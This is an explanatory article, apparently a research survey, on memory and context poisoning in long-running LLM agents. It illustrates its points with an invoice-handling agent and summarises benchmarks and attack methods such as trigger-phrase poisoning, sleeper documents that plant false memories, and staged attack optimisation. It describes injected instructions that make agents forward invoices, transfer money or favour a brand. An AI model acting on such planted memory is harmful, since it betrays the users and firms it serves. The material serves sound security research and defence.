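# Memory and context poisoning in long-running LLM agents, and why scores that depend on memory are brittle

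## How an agent's memory works and where scores come in

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools: it reads a task, uses a tool such as a database query or an email client, reads the result and repeats this until the task is complete. The model itself keeps nothing between calls to it, which *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, describes as independent of one another. An agent that works for weeks therefore needs somewhere to store what it has learned, so developers give agents files, databases and searchable notes.

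Agents keep those notes to guide later work, so an error in them can cause mistakes, sometimes long after the session in which it arose. Notes also complicate the scores people use to grade and train agents. Two agents that have just done the same job in the same way may hold different notes and so behave differently later. A score that ignores the notes misses that difference, but one that covers everything the agent remembers may change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

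### The context window and the memory store

The context window is the text a model can read at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the results of tool calls and the agent's own earlier output. The window has a hard limit, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and models recall details less reliably as the text grows, even well below that limit. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this effect "context rot".

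*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) shows how quickly an agent's context window fills. Its demonstration agent had to compare eight review documents on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long, for a total of roughly 329,000 tokens. With a 200,000-token window, the agent would have stopped after its third turn, before writing the final synthesis.

An agent's memory store is whatever it keeps outside the context window and can read again later. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a very simple store, a directory of files. The model requests an operation (view, create, edit, rename or delete), the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls, and the result returns to the context window as text. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's software adds an instruction telling the model to look through the directory before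 doing anything else and to assume that the context window could disappear at any moment. Models also hold knowledge in their trained weights, but adding a fact there requires further training. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, finds that most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect.

The memory store affects the model only through retrieval, which means choosing entries from the store and placing them in the context window for the current task. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on selecting memories for agents, distinguishes several routes into the window. Rule files enter in full before the loop starts, ordinary files enter when the agent opens them, and some systems search an external store for the fragments most similar to the current task. An error in a rule file therefore reaches every session, while one in a searchable store does harm only when a query retrieves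 it.

Compaction replaces a long history in the window with a shorter summary, which doesn't have to be saved to the store. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the model summarize its message history, then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. In the ageing-research demonstration, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything the agent had read, and the next turn began with fewer than 6,000 tokens in the window. Anthropic advises developers of long-running agents to consider using both compaction, to keep the window small, and memory files, to keep information that must not be lost when the history is summarized.

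### An agent that handles invoices

An agent might handle a firm's incoming invoices for months. It compares each invoice with the purchase order, asks staff when something looks off, posts or holds the payment, and keeps notes on suppliers and approvals. When an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, such an agent can post it automatically, route it to a procurement specialist or send it for compliance review (Kirchdorfer et al., 2026, *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*). The right choice depends on facts about the firm that the LLM does not contain. In the paper's example, one subsidiary assigns its procurement specialists by plant, so anyone who chose by product category would pick the wrong person.

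The agent can keep such facts in several forms. A raw record is the full log of a session, including the invoice, the question to a clerk and the clerk's reply. It is complete but long, and most of it will never be needed again. An extracted fact is a single statement drawn from such logs. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent infers that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. This fact is easier to use than the three episodes, but someone who reads it alone can't see the evidence for it. A summary condenses a period of work, such as a month of dealings with one supplier.

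Rules and skills tell the agent how to act. A rule might be that payments above a certain sum go to the finance manager. A skill can be runnable code. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine as a small program after verifying that it works. Linked notes connect entries, so retrieving a supplier's entry also brings up its contract and the person who approved it.

Real systems mix these forms. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory under attack, compares five open-source systems. Mem0 extracts facts, A-MEM links notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations, Letta arranges memory in layers, and Memora links extracted facts to the episodes they came from. A system may not return everything it stores. Graphiti keeps fairly complete records of each session, but its search returns facts about relations, so a stored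 detail may never reach the model.

### One cycle of retrieving, acting and writing

Yang and colleagues also supply a compact notation for the cycle. Sessions carry numbers, and session $t$ covers one task and starts with a fresh context window. Before the agent begins work, the system retrieves:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request in session $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ is the whole state of the memory store as the previous session left it. The Greek letter $\rho$ (rho) stands for the system's search procedure, whatever that happens to be. Its result, $c_t$, is the text that goes into the window together with the request. The agent then acts, and its session leaves a trajectory $\tau_t$ (tau): the request, every action with the observation that followed it, and the final response. Once the session ends, the system writes:

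$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

$U$, for update, covers everything the system does to turn the old store and the new trajectory into the new store $M_t$. This may include extracting facts, merging entries or linking them. The store starts empty ($M_0 = \emptyset$) unless the developer fills it beforehand.

Suppose that in session 12, the invoice agent receives a bill from a packaging supplier for 38 euros more than the purchase order. Retrieval finds nothing about this supplier, so the agent asks the accounts clerk, who replies that the supplier always lists freight on a separate line and that differences of up to 50 euros are fine. The agent posts the invoice, and the system writes a note: "Packaging supplier bills freight separately; accounts clerk, 12 March, accepts differences up to 50 euros." This note is about as harmless as the entry in Anthropic's sample code, which records that a customer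 prefers email follow-ups.

In June, in session 57, the same supplier's invoice is 41 euros over. The request $x_{57}$ names the supplier, the search finds the note in $M_{56}$, the note enters the window as part of $c_{57}$, and the agent posts the invoice without asking anyone. The agent's behaviour has changed because of one line of text, without any retraining of the model. That line had to survive 44 further updates, any of which could have merged, reworded or deleted it.

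Old memory shapes new memory in two ways. $U$ starts from the old store, and the trajectory it adds already reflects what the agent retrieved. The June session may leave its own entry recording that the agent accepted a freight difference as usual. That looks like a second piece of evidence for the rule, although it comes entirely from the first. Yang and colleagues leave the retrieved text out of the record that the system writes from, which stops old entries from being copied straight back, but the agent's actions still follow from those entries. Du, who writes the loop with an update after every step, concludes that one bad write can pollute the store for many later steps. In Du's version, the update also receives any reward-like signal, so a score can affect what the agent remembers as well as grade what it did.

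### Three sources of corruption

The first danger to the memory store is hostile input. Yang and colleagues describe an email with a planted instruction, worded as a user preference, to forward outgoing invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory that obeys the email may leak one invoice. If the system stores the instruction as a preference, the agent may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. This is memory poisoning, in which an outsider causes false or hostile content to enter the memory store and the agent later uses it. Context poisoning is broader and covers any false or hostile content in the context window that distorts later steps, whether or not the system ever stores it.

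An agent can also corrupt its own memory by mistake, with no outsider involved. Our invoice agent might misread the clerk's 50 as 500, or conclude from one packaging firm that every supplier bills freight separately. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, make the same distinction between an attacker who injects misleading entries and an agent that records its own wrong experience. Screening incoming mail for attackers doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes. Such mistakes can also be hard to correct because they change what the agent does next. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain tool call always fails, so it never makes the call that would prove it wrong.

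Summarising and age degrade memory even when every entry was correct at first. After a few rounds of condensing, "accepts differences up to 50 euros" can become "accepts freight differences", which loses the limit. Isabella He checked the summary from the ageing-research run for six details and found all three high-level facts but none of the three obscure figures from the appendix tables. The check covered only one summary, and its six questions were chosen in the expectation of this result. It also only searched for strings such as "18" and "60", which could appear by chance, so the missing figures are better evidence than the facts it found. The missing figures are consistent with Anthropic's warning that overly aggressive compaction drops details whose importance becomes clear only later.

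A memory entry can also become wrong without being altered, because the facts it records change. In one case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of safety in office agents, an accounts-payable supervisor asks an assistant on 19 October to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The approval table of January 2025 puts that limit at 100,000, but a notice of 9 October cut it to 50,000 from 15 October. The assistant should therefore register the payment and refer the approval to the finance manager. In the benchmark, the assistant can look up both documents. An agent that instead relied on the January figure it had copied into its notes would approve a payment that the supervisor had no authority to approve.

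Memory drift is the common name for gradual corruption without an attacker, whether it comes from the agent's errors, stale entries or repeated summarising.

### What assigns a score, and what the scorer reads

A test of the final result checks the state of the world after the agent has finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this state the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript, the full record of the run. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the invoice agent, the equivalent test would check the ledger.

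An LLM judge is a language model that grades an agent's work, usually against written criteria. It can assess open-ended answers that no fixed test anticipates, but its grades vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can build working agents, uses both fixed checks and an LLM judge on a set of 60 supplier invoices. The fixed checks make up 80 per cent of the score and cover whether the agent flagged the right invoices, what share of the faulty ones it caught and whether it named the correct type of fault. The LLM judge determines the other 20 per cent, based on whether the agent's stated reason is specific enough for accounts staff to act on.

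Developers also use scores to train models. A training reward is a number that a learning algorithm adjusts the model to increase. A value estimate is a forecast, partway through a task, of the reward still to come. Comparing the estimates before and after a step suggests whether the step helped. Developers can also train how an agent handles memory this way. Agentic Memory, a system in Du's survey, learns through rewards when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard entries.

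A stored score is a rating of usefulness or success that stays with a memory entry and affects how the agent reuses it. Asadolahi and colleagues represent an entry as a task, the agent's response and a rating. They treat the rating as a reward because it influences which past cases the agent retrieves or trusts, even though the model's weights never change in their setting.

These scorers read different information. Here, *scored state* means the information that a grader, reward function or value estimate reads when it assigns a score, though this is not an established term. For the ledger test, the scored state is a few rows in a database. For an LLM judge, it may be the whole transcript, including any notes the agent retrieved. For a value estimate, it may be the text in the context window at that moment. Memory entries that the agent hasn't retrieved are usually not part of any of these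 scored states.

A score is *brittle* if it changes when irrelevant memory changes, or if it stays the same when relevant memory differs. (Anthropic uses the word differently, for coded checks that reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern.) An example of the first kind is an LLM judge marking the June invoice down because the transcript includes a note that a supplier prefers email. The second kind occurs when two copies of the agent both post the June invoice correctly, but one has the full freight note and the other's note is missing the 50-euro limit. Their ledgers and scores are the same despite the difference in memory.

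Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. The two equal scores are right as a judgement of the June invoice but wrong as a forecast of the agents' work in July, when one agent may accept a freight difference of 400 euros that the other stops. In reinforcement learning, a description of the present has the Markov property if knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. The ledger on its own does not have this property.

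## How hostile content enters memory and changes later behaviour

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, including emails, web pages, shared documents and the results of tool calls. A prompt injection is text in this material that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because an LLM receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between the user's request and the text of an email. An ordinary injection ends with the session, so an attacker who wants to repeat the damage has to get the agent to read the text again.

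When an agent has a memory store, one exposure to hostile text can be enough to change its later behaviour, as with the planted preference for forwarding invoices. The text also loses its origin when the system saves it, so a stranger's claim about a supplier's bank details is stored as a plain statement about that supplier, beside the clerk's rule about freight. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that current agents keep no robust record of where an entry came from, yet treat whatever they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

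### Writing, retrieval and use

Planted text affects a later session only if the system writes it to the memory store, a later search retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Any of these steps can fail. The program that extracts facts may discard the text, the search may miss it because the next task is unrelated, or the model may read it and ignore it.

Suppose an attack has a 0.9 chance of getting its text written. In each later session, the system then has a 0.5 chance of retrieving the entry, and the model has a 0.4 chance of acting on it once retrieved. The expected share of later sessions that the attack affects is:

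$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.18$$

That looks modest, but the attacker may need only one success. Once the entry is in the store, each session has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of going wrong and a 0.8 chance of going right. If the sessions are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the next ten goes wrong is:

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.80$$

The 0.9 is outside the bracket because the write to memory is attempted only once. If it fails, all ten sessions are safe, so the total probability cannot exceed 0.9, however many sessions the agent runs. Treating the sessions as ten independent draws at 0.18 would wrongly give 0.86.

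Independence between sessions is a strong assumption, because an agent that handles the same supplier every day may retrieve the entry every time or never. In the extreme case, where all ten sessions have the same outcome, the chance of at least one bad session falls back to 0.18.

Researchers also define "attack success rate" differently. Dash and colleagues use the term for the share of attempts that leave the attacker's instruction in the store. Yang and colleagues use it for the share that succeed in the same session in which the agent reads the hostile text. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, use it for the share of later answers that follow the attacker's claim. A reported rate of 80 per cent could therefore measure how often attacks write to memory or how often they change behaviour, and only the change in behaviour is harmful.

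### Four ways in, and nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. In the most direct, the content includes an instruction to remember something, and the agent stores it as given. In the second, the developer's standing instructions may be to save anything relevant, and the model decides what is relevant. The third is compaction, where some agents summarise their context when the window fills up or the session ends and save the summary to memory. In the fourth, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill, so a step that an outsider inserted into the task can become part of the skill.

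They trace the danger in these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from when several share the context window. Two more are in the prompts, where developers describe what to save in vague terms and don't instruct the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources during compaction.

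The other five come from system design. Once the agent decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is saved. All sources share one context window, so any of them can influence what the agent writes. An outsider can supply enough text to trigger compaction while the hostile content is still in the context window. New skills go into use without inspection. When an agent refines its own skills, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions can build on a planted step.

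To measure the effect of these weaknesses, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on seven kinds of work, such as email, calendars and running code. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both with the model GPT-OSS-120B and default settings. After each task, an LLM judge searched the agent's memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase. If it found one, the researchers asked the agent a related question in a new session, and the judge decided whether the response followed the instruction. The percentages for changed behaviour therefore cover only attacks that had been written to memory.

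| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: behaviour changed once written | HERMES: written | HERMES: behaviour changed once written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Invented fact, worded like ordinary information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
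| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Planted step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for an agent gives the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour. On OpenClaw, commands that wait for the user's agreement entered memory almost four times as often as open commands, yet both changed later behaviour in only 8 or 9 per cent of attempts. On HERMES, the same two attacks changed it in about 70 and 37 per cent of attempts, respectively.

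Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the systems' designs. HERMES saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters and places that memory in the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. They conclude that the features meant to help an agent on long tasks also make it easier to poison. The explanation is plausible, but the systems differ in several ways, and the experiment didn't vary these one at a time. In the email, chat and web cases, the hostile text arrived in a labelled block that the agent had been told to treat as untrusted. An agent in real use would receive such text through its tools, perhaps without that warning.

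### What the attacker has to control

Early work assumed that the attacker could add entries to the agent's memory database. In AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an outsider plants a few entries, which may be possible because a third party hosts the database or because it draws on pages that anyone can edit. Searchable databases commonly use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The attacker chooses a short trigger phrase, puts it in the planted entries, and adjusts it until queries containing the phrase form a tight cluster far from ordinary queries. A query with the trigger then retrieves the planted entries, while other queries work almost as before.

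Chen and colleagues tested this on three agents running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. They planted 20 entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 among a health-records agent's 700 experiences. On average, 81.2 per cent of triggered queries retrieved only planted entries, and 62.6 per cent ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. The success rate of over 80 per cent in the paper's abstract therefore matches the retrieval figure.

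Even the lower figure may be too high. BadChain, an older attack run for comparison, filled the search results with planted entries in 2.8 per cent of one set of question-answering tests, but scored 44.4 per cent on final effect. The gap may include tests where the agent retrieved a mixture of planted and genuine entries, and others where it made an ordinary mistake that the measure counted as a success.

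The MINJA attack (Dong et al., 2025) requires no access to the agent's memory database. The attacker shares the agent's memory with other users and sends it queries that look ordinary. These queries contain bridging steps that lead the agent to record a chain of reasoning towards a wrong answer, and the attacker gradually shortens the queries. The attacker has to write separate text for each question they target.

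Wang and colleagues reran MINJA on three agents with a memory store that keeps every exchange word for word. The poisoned text entered memory every time. The personal assistant's later answers followed it on 45 per cent of the attacked questions, the financial agent's on 29 per cent and the medical agent's on 6 per cent. The attack was also easy to notice, because the personal assistant's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 93 to 46 per cent. Wang and colleagues, who designed a competing attack, also found that MINJA is considerably weaker against stores that select and rewrite text.

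Their own attack, MemPoison, targets such stores. Its main setting is a workplace assistant with one memory for a whole chat channel, where any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can send it messages. When each user has a separate memory, an attacker can instead use a document that the agent reads. When the memory system rewrites text, it may drop the trigger phrase as noise, paraphrase it, or store it apart from the false claim it should activate. Wang and colleagues therefore link the phrase and the claim in one statement and make the phrase resemble a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text.

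They placed one poisoned entry among 2,000 ordinary ones, again with three agents, and tried three memory systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0). Between 91 and 100 per cent of attempts stored both the phrase and the claim, and 77 to 95 per cent of later queries containing the phrase produced the attacker's answer. With Mem0 and the personal assistant, queries containing the phrase produced that answer 95 per cent of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 82 to 89 per cent of the time for six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

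Write rates and behaviour rates have to be kept separate, because a stored entry may not change what the agent does. When Wang and colleagues removed the statement linking the trigger phrase to the claim, Mem0 still stored both in 49 to 58 per cent of attempts, but no triggered query retrieved the poisoned entry first and no answer changed. The high rates for the full attack cover only queries that contain the trigger, so someone has to type the phrase or the agent has to read a page that contains it.

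*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker. Its "sleeper" attack needs no account, trigger or knowledge of the memory store. The attacker controls only a document that a user asks an assistant to read. The document contains a reusable pattern of text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, which then lies dormant until a related conversation.

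The experiment used 700 pairs of documents and false memories, with documents drawn from news articles, legal filings, code and other ordinary material. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference or belief, and in 200 it concerned actions with tools. When models managed their own memory, the share of conversational false memories they saved ranged from 64.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. For false memories about actions, the share ranged from 6.5 per cent for Sonnet to 97 per cent for GPT-5.4. False memories were generally saved less often when a separate program decided what to save. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer of them when the surrounding software used memory tools and document formatting modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

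For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put the false memories into the store themselves, so that a model which seldom wrote them still gave enough cases to study. If a new conversation concerned a related topic, a memory manager retrieved the false entry 90 to 98 per cent of the time. On unrelated topics it did so in 3 to 18 per cent of cases. Once the entry was in the window of an agent working on a related task, it produced the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of tests. (The paper's introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, but the results table gives it as use after retrieval.)

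Together, the stages changed behaviour in 41 to 73.9 per cent of related conversations and 3 to 66 per cent of related agent tasks, but in at most 5 per cent of unrelated tasks. An attacker who can guess what an agent will work on therefore doesn't need a secret phrase to trigger the attack. For example, a false note about the packaging supplier would be most dangerous when that supplier's next invoice arrives, because it would then look like useful background.

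The three stages also interfere with one another. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four document-based attacks on four memory systems. Adding cues to make the hostile text easier to retrieve lowered the average write rate from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. The memory systems then removed some of those cues when they reworded the text, so retrieval fell from 93.1 per cent for the original text to 77.9 per cent for the saved version.

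Their own attack, PipePoison, runs a draft on local copies of agent systems, finds the stage that does most to block it, and revises the draft for that stage alone. It scores the three stages as $w$, $r$ and $u$, for writing, retrieval and use, and calculates a loss for each:

$$\ell_w = 1 - w, \qquad \ell_r = w(1 - r), \qquad \ell_u = wr(1 - u)$$

If the scores are probabilities, as in the example with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the losses at the three stages are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.27. They add up to 0.82, the difference between the attack's 0.18 chance of success and certainty. Retrieval accounts for more than half of that loss, so improving the write rate further would gain the attacker little. A defender can use the same figures as a guide to which stage stops the most attacks.

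Zang and colleagues tested the attack on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, using GPT-5.4 and 1,000 ordinary memories in each store. On average, the harmful claim was still intact after being written to memory in 76.1 per cent of cases, and the agent acted on it in 73.4 per cent. Without the poison, agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35 per cent of cases. The retrieval rate was higher than the write rate, at 94.2 per cent, because it counts any entry derived from the hostile text, including entries that have lost the harmful claim.

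The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the victim's system either. Zang and colleagues tuned attack text on three set-ups. It changed behaviour in 71 to 72 per cent of cases on those set-ups, and in 66 to 69 per cent on others that shared only some of their components. But the later queries always came from the subject area the attacker had targeted. A stored attack has fewer chances to work on an agent with a more varied workload.

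### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow a single piece of hostile text through a sequence of sessions that share one memory. They chained tasks from an existing benchmark into 155 of these sequences, called trajectories. In 93 trajectories, all tasks come from one of four domains: office work, travel, banking or the chat program Slack. Another 31 mix the domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed trajectories, but start with a memory that already holds ordinary conversations from about 48 sessions on average.

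The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more. The text is meant to make the agent do something easy to check, such as send an email to a certain address, transfer 10 dollars or recommend a particular hotel. After that session, an LLM judge checks the memory store for the payload, counting a full copy, a paraphrase or a fragment. The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the judge finds one. The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which such an entry reaches the context window.

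Two further measures, which Yang and colleagues call behavioural reach, concern what the agent does. For session $t$ of trajectory $j$, let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's aim and 0 if it doesn't. The trajectory has $T_j$ sessions, and the hostile text arrives in session $t_{0,j}$. Reach at the level of tasks is the share of later sessions that the attack affects, pooled over all trajectories:

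$$\text{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t > t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_{0,j})}$$

Trajectory-level reach is the share of trajectories with at least one affected later session. The two measures correspond to the 0.18 and 0.80 in the earlier example. Both exclude the session in which the agent first reads the text, so they measure only effects carried through memory.

Yang and colleagues used two versions of the hostile text. One was plain. For the other, an LLM revised the text repeatedly for each memory system, using results from a separate practice environment. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent and all tasks from one domain, they obtained these rates:

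| Memory system | Written | Later sessions that retrieve it | Later sessions affected | Trajectories affected | Later sessions affected, tuned text | Trajectories affected, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
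| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the plain text almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because it extracts separate facts and loses some of the detail. The systems differ more in how often they retrieve the text than in how often they store it. A-MEM searches whole session notes, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the session it came from, including any hostile text in it. Graphiti retrieves the poison least often because its search leaves out much of what it stores. When sessions retrieved the plain text, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of them, and in 14 per cent with Mem0.

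In Letta's row, the assumption of independent sessions fails badly. If each later session were a separate draw at Letta's rate for the plain text, about 64 per cent of trajectories of these lengths would contain an affected session. Only 16.7 per cent did, and those had about seven affected sessions each. Part of Letta's memory, its core block, enters the context window in every session. Poison that got into this block kept working, and otherwise it mostly had no effect. In one run with the tuned text, the first session wrote the attacker's instruction into the core block, and it was still at the head of the supplied memory in session 20.

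Tuning the text made it affect later sessions more often on every system. On Mem0 and Graphiti, it also made the attack less likely to succeed immediately. With Mem0, tuning lowered the immediate success rate from 21 to 9.7 per cent of runs but raised the share of later sessions affected from 7.9 to 21 per cent. A safety test that stopped after the first session would make the tuned text look like the weaker attack.

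MemoryDojo also distinguishes two ways that poison lasts. Persistence means that a later session retrieves an entry from the original write. Propagation means that a later session retrieves an entry that was created or altered in a session after the original write. Propagation can happen when the agent obeys the poisoned instruction and the system records what the agent did.

With the plain text, 60 to 82 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved only original entries, and at most 8 per cent retrieved only newer ones. The rest retrieved both. With the tuned text, the share that retrieved any newer entries rose from 40 to 63 per cent in A-MEM and from 23 to 54 per cent in Letta. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries that agree can make a hostile instruction look like an established requirement. The invoice agent's June note about freight would have seemed to confirm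 the March one in this way. Deleting the original entry would leave the newer entries derived from it in place.

The choice of model changes the results as much as the choice of memory system. Yang and colleagues reused the tuned texts with three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the poison in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved the poison less often, but the agent acted on it in 46 per cent. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved the poison in 38 per cent of later sessions, and the agent followed it in 0.3 per cent. Memora was the most exposed system with the same model, at 49 per cent of later sessions. A safety ranking of memory systems therefore holds only for the model used in the test.

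Old, harmless memories offer some protection because they take up space in the window that the poison could otherwise fill. In the trajectories that began with a long conversation history, the attack affected 5.3 per cent of later sessions with Memora, 4.7 per cent with A-MEM, 2.6 per cent with Mem0, 1.5 per cent with Graphiti and none with Letta. Letta had been the most exposed system in the table with tuned text, but here its established memory mostly kept the poison out of the core block. The share of trajectories with at least one affected session was still 45 per cent for Memora and 31 per cent for A-MEM, because the small rates add up over an average of about 21 later sessions.

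In these runs, the agents passed 70 to 83 per cent of the checks on whether they had done the user's task, and Yang and colleagues judge that poisoning lowered this rate only slightly. A grader that used only these checks could give a good score to an agent whose memory held an instruction to send money to a stranger. However, poisoning made agents that used A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations.

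### Attacks on real products

Sleeper attacks can also plant false memories in publicly available assistants. Pulipaka and colleagues took a sample of attacks that had already worked in their experiments and tried them by hand on the public web interfaces of three assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. Because the sample included only attacks that had already succeeded, Claude's result is consistent with its low write rates elsewhere. The results show that an attack that writes a false memory in the laboratory usually does so in the product too. The counts cover only written memories, not later behaviour.

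Dash and colleagues list other cases reported by security researchers, involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The Bedrock report, from Palo Alto Networks in 2025, describes hostile web pages that leave lasting instructions in an agent's memory. The Microsoft report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published by the company's Defender security team in February 2026, calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Pulipaka and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that such attacks are practical in realistic settings.

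Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments fit the commercial motive in Microsoft's title. False memories promoting a product or sabotaging the user's work were among the easiest to plant, while ones meant to leak data were among the hardest. A seller who wants an assistant to favour its brand can publish text that plants such a memory on its own pages and wait for the assistant to read it. The seller gains even if only a small share of later recommendations change.

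None of this shows that attackers use memory poisoning widely. The success rates measure what happens after an agent reads prepared text, not how many agents encounter such text outside an experiment. Much of the evidence also comes from people whose job is to look for weaknesses.

However, the small number of known victims is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ordinary prompt injection. Weeks may pass between the agent reading a hostile document and acting on it, and by then the original text has left the context window. The memory that remains looks like one of the user's own preferences. Someone who discovers that an invoice agent has been paying the wrong account will probably investigate, but a shopping assistant that keeps suggesting one brand of drink may never draw a complaint.

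## How memory goes wrong without an attacker

An invoice agent can pay a bill it should have held even if it never reads a hostile email. Software that shortens the agent's memory may drop a condition, or the memory may contain a fact that is no longer true or a rule that was wrong from the start.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts facts, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working. It argues that mistakes last and add up when an agent rewrites its own memory store, whereas in older systems that search a fixed set of documents, a mistake affects only one retrieval.

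### One approval rule, three summaries

Suppose the finance manager sends our invoice agent a message in March, and the agent then works long enough to compact its context three times. The wording below is invented, but researchers have measured each kind of loss it shows.

| Version | What the agent can read | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | The packaging supplier's extra charge is probably freight, though nobody has checked. Accept differences up to 50 euros. Above that, don't pay until I confirm. | |
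| First summary | The packaging supplier's extra charge is freight. Accept differences up to 50 euros. Above that, wait for the finance manager's confirmation. | A guess became a fact |
| Second summary | The packaging supplier's extra charge is freight. Accept differences up to 50 euros. | The instruction to wait disappeared |
| Third summary | The packaging supplier bills freight on top of the order. Accept the difference. | The limit disappeared |

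Each version is close to the one before it, so a reviewer who compared only neighbouring versions might approve all three. In July the agent has only the last version, so when an invoice arrives 400 euros over the purchase order, nothing in the context window suggests that it should stop.

More careful reading wouldn't help. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains why in terms of belief. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the task, $h_t$ the full history and $m_t$ the summary. An agent with the whole history can form the belief $P(s_t \mid h_t)$. An agent with only the summary has to average over every history that could have produced it:

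$$P(s_t \mid m_t) = \sum_h P(h \mid m_t)\,P(s_t \mid h)$$

From the third summary, the agent can't tell whether the manager set a limit of 50 euros, a limit of 500 euros, or no limit at all.

Whether the damage grows with each summary depends on how the agent writes them. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on compressing the state of multi-step searches, compares rewriting a summary with adding to it. Let $Z_k$ stand for the details an agent confirmed in round $k$, and $\sigma_k$ for the summary it wrote then. If the agent writes each new summary from the previous one plus new material, and the new material doesn't repeat those details, then:

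$$I(Z_k;\sigma_k) \geq I(Z_k;\sigma_{k+1}) \geq \dots \geq I(Z_k;\sigma_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The inequality means that lost details can't be recovered from later summaries, but it doesn't determine how quickly they are lost. A summariser that copied the limit correctly every time would lose nothing. The inequality no longer applies if the agent rereads the manager's message. *ConCise* avoids the problem by appending each conclusion and never rewriting it.

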